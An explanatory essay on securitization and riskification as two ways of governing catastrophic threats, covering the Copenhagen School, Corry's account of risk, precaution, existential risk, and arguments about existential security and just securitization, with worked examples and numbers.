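# Riskification and securitization: two ways of governing catastrophic threats

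## What it means to treat a danger as a security threat or as a risk

In security studies, securitization and riskification are two ways of presenting a danger and justifying a response to it. Securitizing a danger means persuading an audience that it threatens the survival of something valued, such as a state or a people, so that emergency measures become legitimate. Riskifying a danger means presenting it as a set of conditions that make future harm possible, which justifies lasting precaution and building a stronger capacity to cope.

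A government can treat the same danger as a security threat or as a risk. It treats pandemics as a security threat when it declares an emergency, closes the border and rules by decree, and as a risk when it spends twenty years on disease surveillance, stockpiles and hospital beds. Most governments do some of each, but the two responses have different justifications and tend to put different people in charge.

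The term "securitization" comes from the work of the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver in the late 1980s, and "riskification" from a 2012 article by Olaf Corry. Securitization in this sense is unrelated to the financial practice of bundling loans into tradable assets.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

During the 1980s, many scholars wanted to widen the study of security beyond armies to the environment, welfare and migration. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver objected that these reformers had not questioned the assumptions that security exists independently of how people describe it and that more of it is always better. He proposed studying what happens when someone uses the word, borrowing the idea of a speech act from the philosophy of language. A person who makes a promise, places a bet or names a ship does something by speaking. In the same way, an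 official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to stop it.

Wæver and the British scholar Barry Buzan became the best-known members of what others call the Copenhagen School. With Jaap de Wilde, they turned the idea into a general method. Their book *Security* (1998) treats security as a particular type of politics that people can practise on almost any issue.

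The British decision to invade Iraq in 2003 shows the steps of securitization. The speaker, Prime Minister Tony Blair, named Britain and its allies as the referent object, meaning the thing that the speaker says needs protection. He then claimed that Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction endangered their survival. Such a claim is only a "securitizing move" until an audience accepts it, which completes the securitization. Acceptance permits exceptional measures, which are actions outside the rules that normally bind the speaker, and in Blair's case the measure was war. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) stresses that such measures can be harsh and hard to check because they escape the ordinary control of the legal and political system.

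Wæver reasons that a threat to a state's survival has to come before everything else, because if the state ceases to exist as a sovereign unit, all its other questions become irrelevant. A speaker who claims that survival is at stake risks losing authority if the appeal fails. Small states often avoid the word "security" for a related reason. In Wæver's example, Finland was careful not to label inconveniences from the Soviet Union as security problems when it could do nothing about them.

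A security claim can succeed even if the threat is not real. The invasion of Iraq went ahead, though the country turned out to have no such stockpiles. *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) explains that the Copenhagen School studies the conditions under which a security claim succeeds, not whether it is true. The speaker has to follow the accepted form of a security argument and hold a position of authority. Features of the alleged threat also matter, since tanks on a border are easier to present as a threat than a trend in rainfall.

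The theory is weakest in its account of the audience. Stritzel asks which audience counts when there are several, and what acceptance could mean under a dictator. For example, Paul Roe's study of the Iraq case, which Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka discuss in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, found that Blair failed to win the moral support of the public but won the formal agreement of Parliament. Scholars also disagree about how to tell whether an audience has accepted anything. Looking for a change in policy is one practical proposal, but a researcher who takes a policy change as proof of securitization cannot then ask whether securitization changes policy. Balzacq drops the sharp line between normal and exceptional politics from his own definition.

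### Why the Copenhagen School wanted less security

Securitization theory was meant more as a warning than as a manual for getting attention. Vuori (2015), in *Securitization Forum*, recalls that Wæver developed it in late Cold War Europe to serve desecuritization. The 1998 book describes desecuritization as "the shifting of issues out of emergency mode and into the normal bargaining process" of politics and, as Hansen (2012) notes in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, calls it the preferred "long-range option".

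Wæver had the communist governments of Eastern Europe in mind. They tied public order to the survival of the regime, so almost any demand for change could count as an attack on the state. The West German chancellor Willy Brandt addressed this problem with his policy of détente. By accepting the status quo, he eased some of the regimes' fears, which also took away some of their excuses. Wæver thinks this softened Eastern societies and helped prepare the collapse of 1989, when nobody in the ruling elites would issue the call to order. He summarized the lesson as "less security, more politics!"

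He has this preference because he thinks elites decide what counts as a security problem and can easily use that power for themselves. By contrast, in Hansen's account, politicizing an issue means claiming that it matters to society and opening it to debate.

Wæver applied the argument to the environment and concluded that it should not become a security issue. He granted that the security label mobilizes people, but pointed out that security as a field concerns a contest between wills, while environmental damage is mostly unintended. He drew on Richard Moss, who warned that security language prompts centralized state responses that suit few environmental problems, and on Daniel Deudney, who feared that it would revive thinking in terms of "us" and "them". A country that looks for threats beyond its borders may well overlook its own pollution. Buzan likewise leaned towards treating the environment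 as part of economics, where producers, consumers and tax collectors would have to account for its costs.

This was only a preference, and Wæver closed the same chapter by conceding that securitization may at times seem necessary, for instance to keep power rivalry from returning to Europe. Desecuritization can also fail. Hansen describes a form she calls silencing, in which an issue leaves the security agenda and drops out of political debate too. Her example comes from Megan MacKenzie's research on Sierra Leone, where women who had fought in the civil war lost out on the funding and attention that male ex-combatants received.

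Most securitization happens between states or peoples, since they can readily cast each other as threats. Macrosecuritization, a term Buzan and Wæver introduced in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), is securitization above the level of the state, with a referent object such as humanity or civilization. A standard example is the Cold War, in which each camp claimed to defend a way of life valid for everyone. The obstacle is again the audience, because humanity has no parliament to accept or refuse the claim. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) reports that none of the many attempts to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far.

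### How risk entered security studies

The idea of risk has more commercial origins than the idea of security. In the fourteenth century, merchants in Italian ports paid investors a premium to bear the loss if a ship sank. Nobody could know whether a given ship would arrive, but an investor who covered many ships could treat sinkings as a fairly regular cost. Suppose two voyages in a hundred end with the loss of a cargo worth 1,000 florins. The average loss is then 20 florins a voyage, and an insurer who charges 25 can expect to pay the claims and keep a profit, provided the rate holds and the ships do not all meet the same storm. The insurer can calculate this premium without identifying an enemy or declaring an emergency.

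The economist Frank Knight identified the limit of the method in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), where he used "risk" only for chances that people can measure and called the rest "uncertainty". Philosophers of decision have since added a third category, ignorance, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists alongside Knight's two. Under risk, a person making a decision knows the possible outcomes and can give each a probability. Under uncertainty, the person knows the outcomes but has no probabilities for them, or only vague ones. Under ignorance, the person doesn't know all the possible outcomes.

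The German sociologist Ulrich Beck wrote about dangers that cannot be calculated. His book *Risk Society* appeared in German in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl reactor accident, and *World Risk Society* followed in 1999. Beck argued that the gravest dangers, such as radiation, toxic chemicals and climate change, are now side effects of modernization's success. They cross borders, as the fallout from Chernobyl did, may take decades to show, and often have so many contributors that no court could assign the blame. An insurer needs a bounded loss, a record of similar cases and some way to settle liability, and all three are missing for these dangers. Beck took private insurers' refusal to cover the full cost of a nuclear accident as a sign of this.

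The boundary is less sharp than he suggested, because a state can make an incalculable danger insurable, at least up to a point, by agreeing to share the insurers' losses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers withdrew terrorism cover, and in 2002 the United States Congress revived the market by promising to pay part of any very large loss.

Beck uses "risk" largely for what Knight called uncertainty, and much of security studies has followed him. A scholar who writes that a government treats climate change "as a risk" therefore does not necessarily mean that anyone has calculated the probabilities.

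Security scholars had begun to borrow from Beck before 2001, but the September 11 attacks made the language of risk common. Planners worried about terrorism had no fixed adversary whose tanks they could count and whose intentions they could guess at, as Cold War planners had in the Soviet Union. Beck added terrorism to his list of world risks in 2002, and the Danish scholar Mikkel Vedby Rasmussen argued in *The Risk Society at War* (2006) that Western governments had come to use force to manage risks. In 2008 British officials published their first National Risk Register, which compared terrorist attacks, floods and pandemic influenza by likelihood and impact.

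Officials who spoke of risk sometimes still wanted urgent action. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the United States to respond to a one per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. Cheney's rule ignored the probability, whereas an insurer would have multiplied the loss by one hundredth.

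### Precaution, resilience and catastrophe on a global scale

Precaution means acting against a possible serious harm before anyone has established how likely it is or how it would come about. The idea comes in large part from regret over acting too late. Regulators long discounted the danger of asbestos because they lacked proof that it caused lung disease, and by the time they had proof, they could no longer prevent much of the damage.

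The most quoted formulation of precaution is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development. Where damage could be serious or irreversible, governments may not put off cost-effective action just because the science is still uncertain. The principle leaves open how much a state must do. In 1998, a group of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists went further at the Wingspread conference. They called for precautionary measures against threats of harm even without full proof of cause and effect, and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Neither text specifies how plausible a threat must be before it counts, and critics have attacked precaution as vague, paralysing and unscientific.

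Resilience is the capacity to absorb a shock, keep essential functions running and recover. Planners build resilience on the assumption that precautions will not prevent all harm. Cutting emissions, for example, is a precaution against climate change, while a city that can run its hospitals through a week without grid power is resilient.

Both ideas matter most where the possible harm is largest. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, and an existential risk is one that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster agency and the International Science Council, treats existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and Toby Ord later defined it as a risk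 that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Commonly proposed examples include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and uncontrolled artificial intelligence.

How great the harm must be to count as a global catastrophe is open to dispute, and the choice of threshold matters:

| Proposed threshold for a global catastrophe | Who proposed it |
|---|---|
| 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses | Bostrom and Milan Ćirković |
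| Death of at least 10% of the world's population | Global Challenges Foundation, 2016 |
| Death of at least 25%, with severe disruption of critical systems such as food | Luke Kemp and colleagues, 2022 |
| Any event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system | Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh, 2014 |

Sundaram and Mani put deaths from COVID-19 at 7 million, with upper estimates of 20 million. The higher figures exceed the lowest of these thresholds but fall far short of 10 per cent of humanity. The influenza of 1918 killed at most 5.4 per cent. Of the three, only the Black Death passed 10 per cent, so researchers have very few cases to learn from. Unlike the other definitions, Baum and Handoh's makes catastrophe depend on the condition of the society as well as the size of the shock.

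The word "existential" has two meanings in this literature. In securitization theory, an existential threat is a danger that a speaker presents as a threat to the survival of a referent object, and the speaker may be wrong or lying. An existential risk is a danger that researchers believe humanity really faces. A government can call a border dispute an existential threat, while a real existential risk may never become a security issue if nobody with authority raises it or no audience cares.

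### Dangers without an enemy

Climate change is a hard case because it fits neither treatment well. Security politics developed to deal with hostile actors and moments of decision, but no one intends to warm the planet, and no single decision will settle the outcome. Insurance developed to cover losses that are frequent, limited and similar, but there is only one planet to observe. Emergency powers are meant to provide speed and first claim on resources, but for a danger that lasts a century, the emergency would have to last a century too. Risk management can be sustained for that long, though it may never receive the money or urgency that the danger warrants.

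Scholars disagree about whether a danger that is vast, uncertain, slow and without an enemy is better treated as a security threat or as a risk. *Existential security* (Sears, 2020) makes the survival of humanity the core value of a new security policy, while Corry argues for treating risk as a separate logic with its own kinds of action. Which is better depends partly on what governments do after adopting either approach.

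## Riskification as a separate logic: Corry's account

In *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), Corry responds to the view, common among scholars by then, that risk had become the new form of security. Dunton (2015), in *The Importance of Risk in Understanding Contemporary Critical Security Theory*, quotes Oliver Kessler and Christopher Daase, who wrote in 2008 that risks had replaced threats at the top of the security agenda, and Karen Lund Petersen, who saw risk overtaking both "security" and "threats" as the dominant concept.

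These scholars were right that security officials spend much of their time on routine work against harms that may never happen. The French scholar Didier Bigo had already argued that the daily habits of police forces, border agencies and intelligence services shape security more than speeches do. Dunton's example is "carding" in Canada, in which police officers stopped people in the street, often without suspecting them of any offence, and recorded their details. They did this without anyone declaring an emergency or claiming that a given passer-by threatened Canada's survival.

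Many scholars widened the idea of securitization to include such practices. As Corry describes their position, risk makes exceptional measures permanent and extends them to dangers that are potential and less than existential.

In a 2005 paper on the war on terror, Rens van Munster compared two ways of handling danger by how officials represent it, what measures they take and what they hope to achieve. In the classic case of securitization, officials represent the danger as an existential threat from an enemy, take exceptional measures and aim to eliminate it. In risk management, they represent the danger as a potential harm, take routine measures such as surveillance and aim to keep it under control. Van Munster treated both as forms of securitization, so an invasion and a passenger-screening programme would both qualify.

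If securitization includes routine action against a possible harm, the concept may come to cover almost everything. Restaurant inspections and motorway crash barriers would count as securitization. Wæver's case against securitization would also weaken, because such measures don't require suspending ordinary politics.

Corry therefore kept securitization narrow and defined riskification as a second kind of speech act. The word is older than his account, and *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance* (Morsut and Engen, 2023) traces it to Heller, who used it in 2002. Corry's contribution was to give riskification its own rules, so that researchers could recognize it without treating it as a weak or creeping form of emergency.

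### Direct and constitutive causes

The rules depend on a distinction between direct and constitutive causes. A direct cause is the agent or event that inflicts a harm, while constitutive causes are the background conditions that make the harm possible. Corry treats threats as direct causes and risks as constitutive ones.

The September 11 attacks had causes of both sorts. The hijackers were the direct cause, while cockpit doors that a passenger could force open and crews trained to cooperate with hijackers were among the conditions that made the attacks possible. The United States invaded Afghanistan to destroy al-Qaeda, which had sent the attackers, and its aviation regulator ordered airlines to fit reinforced doors. The invasion was aimed at a particular enemy, whereas the doors protect against any hijacker. They have stayed on aircraft long after Osama bin Laden's death.

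Corry calls work on such conditions "second-order" security. It deals with the circumstances in which something could do damage, whether or not anyone yet knows what that will be, whereas first-order security deals with whatever is about to do damage.

Peter Gill, whom Dunton cites, distinguishes threat from risk differently. He says that a threat requires an explicit intention to cause harm, while a risk concerns what can go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow. An asteroid on course for a city can be a threat by Corry's definition because it is a direct cause of harm, but Gill's definition excludes it because no one intends the harm. That makes Corry's distinction more useful for natural catastrophes. His distinction also doesn't depend on probability. A city's position below sea level is a constitutive cause of flooding even when engineers are quite certain of its elevation.

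The same thing can be a direct cause of one harm and a background condition of another. In *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change?*, von Lucke, Diez and Wellmann (2013) illustrate Corry's distinction by saying that a security approach tackles climate conflicts, while a risk approach tries to prevent climate change. In their example, war is the direct cause of harm and warming is one of the background conditions. But if the harm is deaths in a heatwave, warming looks much more like the direct cause, and the background conditions are greenhouse gas emissions and badly ventilated flats.

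This is less damaging than it may seem, because Corry is classifying ways of presenting a danger, and a speaker chooses which harm to talk about. Researchers therefore cannot sort dangers into threats and risks just by studying the dangers. They have to look at which harm the speaker describes and what the speaker says will cause it.

For the same reason, a government cannot use Corry's theory to decide how worried to be. The theory would apply equally well to a well-founded flood programme and to an expensive precaution against an imaginary danger. Morsut and Engen contrast it with risk governance, whose specialists ask which risks exist, how to measure them and who should deal with them. Scholars of riskification instead ask why people came to treat one danger as a risk and not another.

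### Securitization, riskification and politicization compared

Corry uses three criteria to compare three ways of presenting an issue. The grammar is the kind of claim a speaker has to make. The political imperative is the plan of action that follows from the claim. The performative effects are what the speaker's words make legitimate if the audience accepts them. Politicization is the ordinary case, in which people argue and bargain over an issue.

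| | Securitization | Riskification | Politicization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | An existential threat will directly harm a valued referent object | Certain conditions make harm to the referent object possible | People want different things and have a choice to make |
| Political imperative | Defend the referent object against the threat | Govern the conditions and make the referent object more resilient | Debate the options and decide between them |
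| Performative effects | Exceptional measures become legitimate | Lasting precaution becomes legitimate | An ordinary policy becomes legitimate, and so does reversing it later |

Securitization and riskification both have a referent object, but securitization directs action at an outside danger, from what Corry, quoted by Morsut and Engen, calls "external and ungovernable threatening others". The speaker can't govern the enemy, so the task is to keep the enemy out or destroy it. Riskification directs much of its action at the referent object itself. For example, a government that riskifies flooding changes where people may build, how high the pumps stand and which hospitals have generators upstairs.

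This is the largest practical difference from van Munster's scheme, in which risk management mostly means watching people who might turn out to be dangerous. Carding is therefore hard to classify. It is routine and open-ended, as one would expect of riskification, but officers direct it at possible offenders and do nothing to make a neighbourhood more resilient.

Riskification can justify extensive intervention. For example, a permanent ban on building in a flood plain may change more lives than a week of martial law. Morsut and Engen describe the policy that replaces emergency action as long-term societal engineering, in which authorities deliberately guide how the public thinks about dangers and acts on them.

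The Copenhagen School has a "securitizing actor", typically a political leader, but Morsut and Engen point out that Corry does not identify an equivalent for riskification. They infer that it must be people with the power to draw up plans and make precautionary measures legitimate. Expert agencies and ministries seem the most likely candidates, though an insurer that refuses to cover houses on a crumbling cliff has some of the same power.

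Riskification also requires an audience to accept the measures, and the problems of identifying that audience carry over from securitization theory. Morsut and Engen illustrate this acceptance with the lockdowns and compulsory masks of the COVID-19 pandemic, which they regard as serious interventions that the public accepted because the authorities explained them openly. But by Corry's criteria a lockdown looks closer to securitization, because it responds to a virus that is already killing people, restricts ordinary liberties and is supposed to end. Openness is desirable in both kinds of politics, so it doesn't help to distinguish them. A permanent system for monitoring sewage for new viruses would have been a better example.

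### Why precaution has no end date

A government can hope that a threat will end, for example when an enemy surrenders, an asteroid misses, or deterrence holds until a hostile regime collapses. Even when a threat lasts for decades, as it did in the Cold War, everyone involved has an idea of what the end would look like.

The conditions that make harm possible are harder to eliminate, because they are often part of what people want to protect. A country that runs on electricity could end its vulnerability to blackouts only by giving up the grid, which nobody wants. Engineers can reduce the vulnerability by adding spare transformers and backup generators, but they then have to maintain this equipment and check whether new technology has created new weaknesses. In a passage that Morsut and Engen quote, Corry accordingly describes the result of riskification as "programmes for permanent changes".

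Precautionary work has to continue even when it succeeds. Suppose a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year. The chance that it happens at least once in a century is then about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99^100). If a precautionary programme halves the yearly chance to 0.5 per cent, the chance over the century falls to about 39 per cent. That would be an excellent result, but the country would still have to prepare for the disaster. A decade without the disaster would not show that the programme could stop, since about 95 per cent of decades would pass without one at the lower rate and about 90 per cent at the higher rate.

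Von Lucke and colleagues add a contrast that Corry's theory doesn't need. They describe risks as typically insurable and security threats as uninsurable, because a threat ends in destruction. This works for house fires, but not for Beck's incalculable dangers or for a catastrophe that would leave no insurers or policyholders. A speaker riskifies human extinction by describing the conditions that could make it possible and asking for lasting precaution, even though no level of extinction is tolerable in the way that some number of house fires is.

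### One volcanic eruption in three grammars

Suppose a wealthy country imports half its grain, and an eruption throws enough sulphur into the upper atmosphere to dim the sun and cut world harvests by a fifth for two years. Three politicians or officials might speak about this, and all could be sincere and well informed.

A month after the eruption, the prime minister tells parliament, "Unless we act now, our people will be starving by spring." The referent object is the nation, and the direct cause of harm is the loss of its food. She asks for powers to ration bread, seize private grain stocks and override export contracts. The measures are supposed to end when the harvests recover, although her government will probably decide when they have.

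Her difficulty is that nobody can defend a country against a volcano that has already erupted. To use the language of defence, she needs something to act against, and the likely candidates are people, such as merchants who hoard or foreign governments that have closed their ports to grain exports. In this case, Wæver's contest between wills may begin only when someone uses the language of security.

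The director of the national food agency might have spoken ten years earlier. "Some volcano will do this eventually," he says. "Whether it causes a famine here depends on how we have arranged our food supply." He lists the conditions that worry him: half the grain comes from abroad, most of that from two regions, and the country stores only six weeks' supply. The referent object is the population and the food system it depends on.

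He can put rough numbers on what he wants. Losing a fifth of the country's grain over two years, or 104 weeks, would leave a gap of about 21 weeks' normal consumption. If a third of the grain normally feeds animals, diverting a quarter of that for two years would free nearly 9 weeks' supply. A 12-week reserve would cover the rest. This works only if foreign suppliers keep shipping the country its usual share of a smaller harvest, so he also wants treaties that discourage export bans. None of these measures has an end date. Someone has to rotate the grain before it spoils, refill the reserve after it is used and revise the plan when diets change.

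A member of the opposition replies that the director has overlooked that doubling the reserve is a choice about who pays, and that she would rather spend the money on hospitals. Grain farmers would profit from the purchases, livestock farmers would want compensation for the lost feed, and buyers in poorer countries might face higher prices while the reserve is being filled. She asks parliament for a debate and a vote, not for the protection of any single thing, and its decision will stand until a later majority changes it.

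The essential difference between the speeches is the kind of cause each speaker names and the kind of action that follows from it, not the timing. A general could declare the next eruption a threat to national survival and demand emergency powers in advance, and the food agency could make its case in the middle of the famine, with the following eruption in mind.

The speeches can also overlap. The director needs money that only parliament can approve, so his programme depends on the politics that the opposition member practises. But if parliament fully accepts his account, it has more or less settled whether to prepare for eruptions, and the remaining argument is about how large the reserve should be.

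### Rereading the claim that climate change became a security issue

Corry tried out his framework on climate change because scholars had looked at the same events there and reached opposite conclusions. Von Lucke and colleagues describe both sides. The Copenhagen School held that attempts to securitize the environment had failed, since no emergency measures had followed. On climate change, governments had failed to extend the Kyoto Protocol to more countries, and one conference after another had ended in non-binding resolutions. Other scholars, including Maria Julia Trombetta and Michael Brzoska, thought climate change had been securitized. Scholars on this side counted as evidence the fact that international bodies were discussing climate change at all and had taken some measures, however small.

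Corry answered that much of this literature had misnamed what it found. Politicians who spoke of "climate security" were often using the language of riskification, describing conditions such as the build-up of greenhouse gases or the exposure of coastal cities and asking for programmes that would run for decades. The lack of emergency measures therefore doesn't prove that they failed, because they had not really been asking for any. Corry's account also explains how alarming talk and undramatic policy could exist side by side for so long.

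The rereading is persuasive about what people said, but its account of what they achieved is easier to doubt. Successful riskification should produce lasting precautions on a scale that bears some relation to the danger, but von Lucke and colleagues report that the Kyoto Protocol in its second period covered only about 15 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. If researchers count every modest policy as riskification, the theory becomes as loose as the widened securitization that Corry wanted to avoid.

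Von Lucke and colleagues would settle the dispute by loosening the definition of securitization. Under their definition, the threat need not be immediate or existential, and the measures need only seem illegitimate in the absence of such a threat. Security and risk are then two ends of a continuum within securitization. They combine these two ends with three kinds of referent object (a territory, individuals and the planet) to get six ways of talking about climate change.

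Their examples show how mixed real speeches and proposals are. A 2007 report by CNA, an American research organization with close ties to the navy, called climate change a serious threat to national security, which is ordinary threat language about a territory. They place a speech by President Barack Obama closer to talk of planetary risk. In it, Obama urged Congress to pass a market-based law on emissions and promised to act through his cabinet if Congress would not. The measures he intended were precautionary and long-term. His impatience with the legislature sounds more like security politics, though he stayed within the normal powers of his office.

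One of von Lucke and colleagues' six categories, "planetary security", creates a difficulty for Corry because it includes drastic and immediate measures such as a worldwide moratorium on greenhouse gas emissions. Emissions are a constitutive cause of most climate harms, and a moratorium would be an exceptional measure aimed directly at them. So a speaker can combine a concern for underlying conditions with a demand for emergency action. Corry's pairings describe how arguments usually go together but don't rule out other combinations. Some critics go further and deny that risk and emergency can be separated at all, while other researchers have found the distinction useful and applied it to flood planning and gas supply.

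### The dangers of risk politics

Corry wrote that risk politics has "its own advantages and dangers", so he did not offer riskification as the safe alternative to securitization. The advantage for a problem like climate change is fairly clear, since a programme that deals with underlying conditions might reduce emissions, whereas an army can at best deal with some of the consequences.

Von Lucke and colleagues, drawing on Corry among others, say that riskification aims to keep a risk at a tolerable level, and they ask for whom it is tolerable. The worst effects of warming fall first on poor people in developing countries, while industrialized countries dominate the debate and some may even benefit from milder weather. The danger is that governments of industrialized countries could manage the risk to their own satisfaction by paying for aid and peacekeeping while doing little about emissions.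 The imaginary food agency could make a similar mistake if it filled its reserve by buying grain on a tight world market and counted the purchase as a gain in resilience, while people elsewhere went without.

Permanence is a danger as well as a strength. A planning rule or screening procedure attracts less attention than an emergency decree, and it has no expiry date for opponents to argue about. Drawing on Bigo's tradition of research into routine security work, von Lucke and colleagues warn that risk politics may gradually change what people regard as normal and lead to a milder but unending state of emergency. This is uncomfortably close to the permanent exceptional measures that Corry had tried to keep separate from risk. He could reply that a measure which is still exceptional belongs under securitization however long it lasts, but after twenty years few people may remember that it was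 exceptional.

Von Lucke and colleagues also point out that people whom experts classify as "at risk" can come to seem dangerous themselves. One official may map the farmers whom drought could ruin, so that they can get insurance or irrigation. Another official may look at the same map, expect those farmers to migrate, and decide to strengthen the border.

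## The case for treating threats to humanity as matters of survival

Some scholars argue that governments should treat threats to humanity as they treat war, because no level of human extinction is tolerable. Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, made this case in his 2020 article on "existential security". Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry (2023), in *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?*, credit him with the first explicit account of what security should mean in the study of existential risk. But they question most of the steps in his argument. Corry is also the scholar who proposed riskification.

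### The elements of existential security

Sears keeps the Copenhagen School's logic of security but makes humankind as a whole the referent object, with its survival as the core value.

Sears focuses on "anthropogenic existential threats", dangers that people create and that could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. *Nathan Sears*, a posthumous tribute, mentions nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics, climate change and artificial general intelligence. An asteroid could kill as many people, but it falls outside the framework because nobody causes it. The restriction makes some sense in a theory of policy, since people who create a danger can also agree to stop.

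Sears would protect humanity through comprehensive capabilities, mutual restraint and resilience. The capabilities presumably include scientific and economic ones as well as armies. An arms-control treaty is a form of mutual restraint, because each side gives up weapons on condition that the other does too. States and global political institutions would carry out this work, and they would have to plan across generations.

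Corry associates resilience and a long time horizon with riskification, so Sears is closer to Corry than the word "security" suggests. Sears uses the language of threat to give humanity's survival priority for money and attention, but some of what he would do with them resembles risk management. He does not give up emergency politics, however, and Hobson and Corry read him as also asking which exceptional measures humanity's survival requires.

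### Why national and human security fall short

National security protects one state, traditionally through armies, alliances and a balance of power. Sears argues that this approach has serious limits against existential threats and could even make them worse. No country can defeat a nuclear winter, and a government that builds more warheads to protect its people increases the destruction a war would bring to everyone, including those people.

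*Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) applies the argument to nuclear deterrence. A government that relies on deterrence threatens enormous destruction to prevent attacks, and it accepts some chance that the threat will fail. Lewis-Jones cites a war game in which teams from two American institutions played out a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan. Three of the 15 rounds ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. The game shows that people trying to defend their own side can reach that outcome step by step, but it can't be used to estimate how likely such a war is, because the players know that nobody will die.

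Human security, which a United Nations report popularized in 1994, makes the individual person the referent object and covers hunger, disease and crime as well as war. Sears finds this inadequate too. One reason to agree is that a framework built around individuals tends to treat human extinction as some eight billion separate deaths, which leaves out the loss of humanity's future. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he saw it between the two wars, because the surviving 1 per cent could rebuild and human history might continue for a very long time.

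### Why survival might come before other goals

The simplest argument for giving survival priority is that every other goal depends on it. Considine (2025) recounts in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age* that the American theorist Kenneth Waltz applied this argument to states, reasoning that only a state whose survival is assured can safely pursue anything else. Wæver reasoned similarly about sovereignty.

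The survival argument works better for humanity than for the states it was meant for. When East Germany ceased to exist in 1990, its citizens went on living, working and voting in another country, whereas nobody would survive the end of humanity.

A related argument is that nobody can compensate for extinction or learn from it. A transport ministry that builds a road knows that some people will die on it, but it can pay their families and redesign junctions that prove dangerous. Fourteenth-century Italian insurers could afford to lose a ship because they had a share in many others, but humanity cannot spread the risk of extinction in this way.

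Weighing survival against other benefits case by case is therefore hazardous, even if each decision looks sensible. Many people might accept a new technology that brings great benefits and a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction. But if humanity accepts a thousand independent gambles of this kind, its chance of surviving them all is about 37 per cent (0.999^1000). Someone who weighs each gamble separately may never notice the total risk. It would be safer to set a limit on the total risk first and weigh the benefits only within that limit.

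Neither argument justifies giving survival absolute priority. Eating is a precondition of everything else people do, but it doesn't follow that they should eat all day. Imagine a programme that kills 10,000 people and lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. Among the eight billion people alive now, it would save 0.008 lives on average. Anyone who gives survival absolute priority has to approve of this programme. A limit on total risk avoids that result and still gives Sears most of what he needs, though someone has to set the limit.

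An economist could reply that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports large efforts to protect humanity. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save, on average, 8,000 people alive today. If each life is worth 10 million dollars, roughly the figure American regulators use, the reduction is worth 80 billion dollars. But a country with 1 per cent of the world's population that counts only its own citizens would value it at 800 million dollars. On this view, governments neglect existential threats because each counts only a small part of the benefit, and the remedy is to count everyone. This supports Sears's choice of humanity as the referent object but gives no particular reason to talk about security.

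Considine objects more fundamentally that survival isn't a neutral goal that everyone shares before politics starts. Nuclear-armed states have used it to justify their readiness to annihilate others. In 1996, the International Court of Justice said it could not conclude whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful when a state's survival was at stake. Sears could answer that these claims are about the survival of states, whereas he wants to put humanity's survival first. But that doesn't fully meet the objection, because many supporters of deterrence sincerely believe that nuclear weapons protect everyone by preventing another world war, while supporters of disarmament believe that the same weapons may kill everyone. Both can accept that humanity's survival comes first and still disagree about whether to keep the weapons.

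### Floyd's conditions for a just securitization

Even if survival deserves priority, it doesn't follow that a government may do anything in its name. Rita Floyd, a political scientist at the University of Birmingham, has worked out conditions for such action in what she calls just securitization theory. She presented the theory in a 2019 book. *The morality of security* (Floyd, Loader and colleagues, 2022) contains her summary of it, responses by four critics and her reply.

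Floyd noticed that most scholars of securitization want less of it, although few people would object to emergency measures against a highly lethal infectious disease. The field had no systematic way to tell when securitization was justified. She focuses on measures that most reasonable people would normally find unacceptable because of the harm or violence involved. Her approach is modeled on just war theory, which has separate rules for starting, fighting and ending a war.

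| Stage | Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Just reason | An objective danger is sufficiently likely to destroy the referent object or its essential character |
| Starting | Just referent | The referent object consists of human beings or serves basic human needs |
| Starting | Right intention | The actor sincerely means to protect the referent object it has named |
| Starting | Proportionality | The expected good of protecting the object is greater than the expected harm |
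| Starting | Chance of success | Securitization is more likely to work than less harmful alternatives |
| Conduct | Proportionality | The measures suit the threat and aim at nothing else |
| Conduct | Necessity | The measures work and do as little harm as possible |
| Conduct | Discrimination | Those who carry out the measures respect certain human rights |
| Ending | Timing | The measures stop once the threat is gone, or immediately if they were unjust |
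| Ending | Action | The actor ideally announces the end in public and withdraws the measures |
| Ending | Long-term aim | The actor repairs relations so that the emergency does not return |

The just reason and the just referent together make up the just cause, without which no other criterion can be met. Floyd's requirement that the threat be "objective" breaks with the Copenhagen School, which leaves open whether a threat is real. For Floyd, only a real threat can justify breaking the rules, so Iraq's supposed weapons stockpiles in 2003 would not qualify, no matter how many people believed they existed. Threats with no enemy behind them can count, including floods, pandemics and harm that people cause unintentionally.

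In just war theory, a government may normally go to war only as a last resort. Floyd deliberately leaves this out of her conditions for permission. A government may securitize when the evidence suggests that this will work better than ordinary politics, even if it hasn't tried every alternative. Trying them all could take too long. If cases of a virus double every three days, a month spent on gentler measures would let them multiply about a thousandfold. Floyd applies last resort only to the duty to securitize, which arises once ordinary politics has failed and the other criteria hold.

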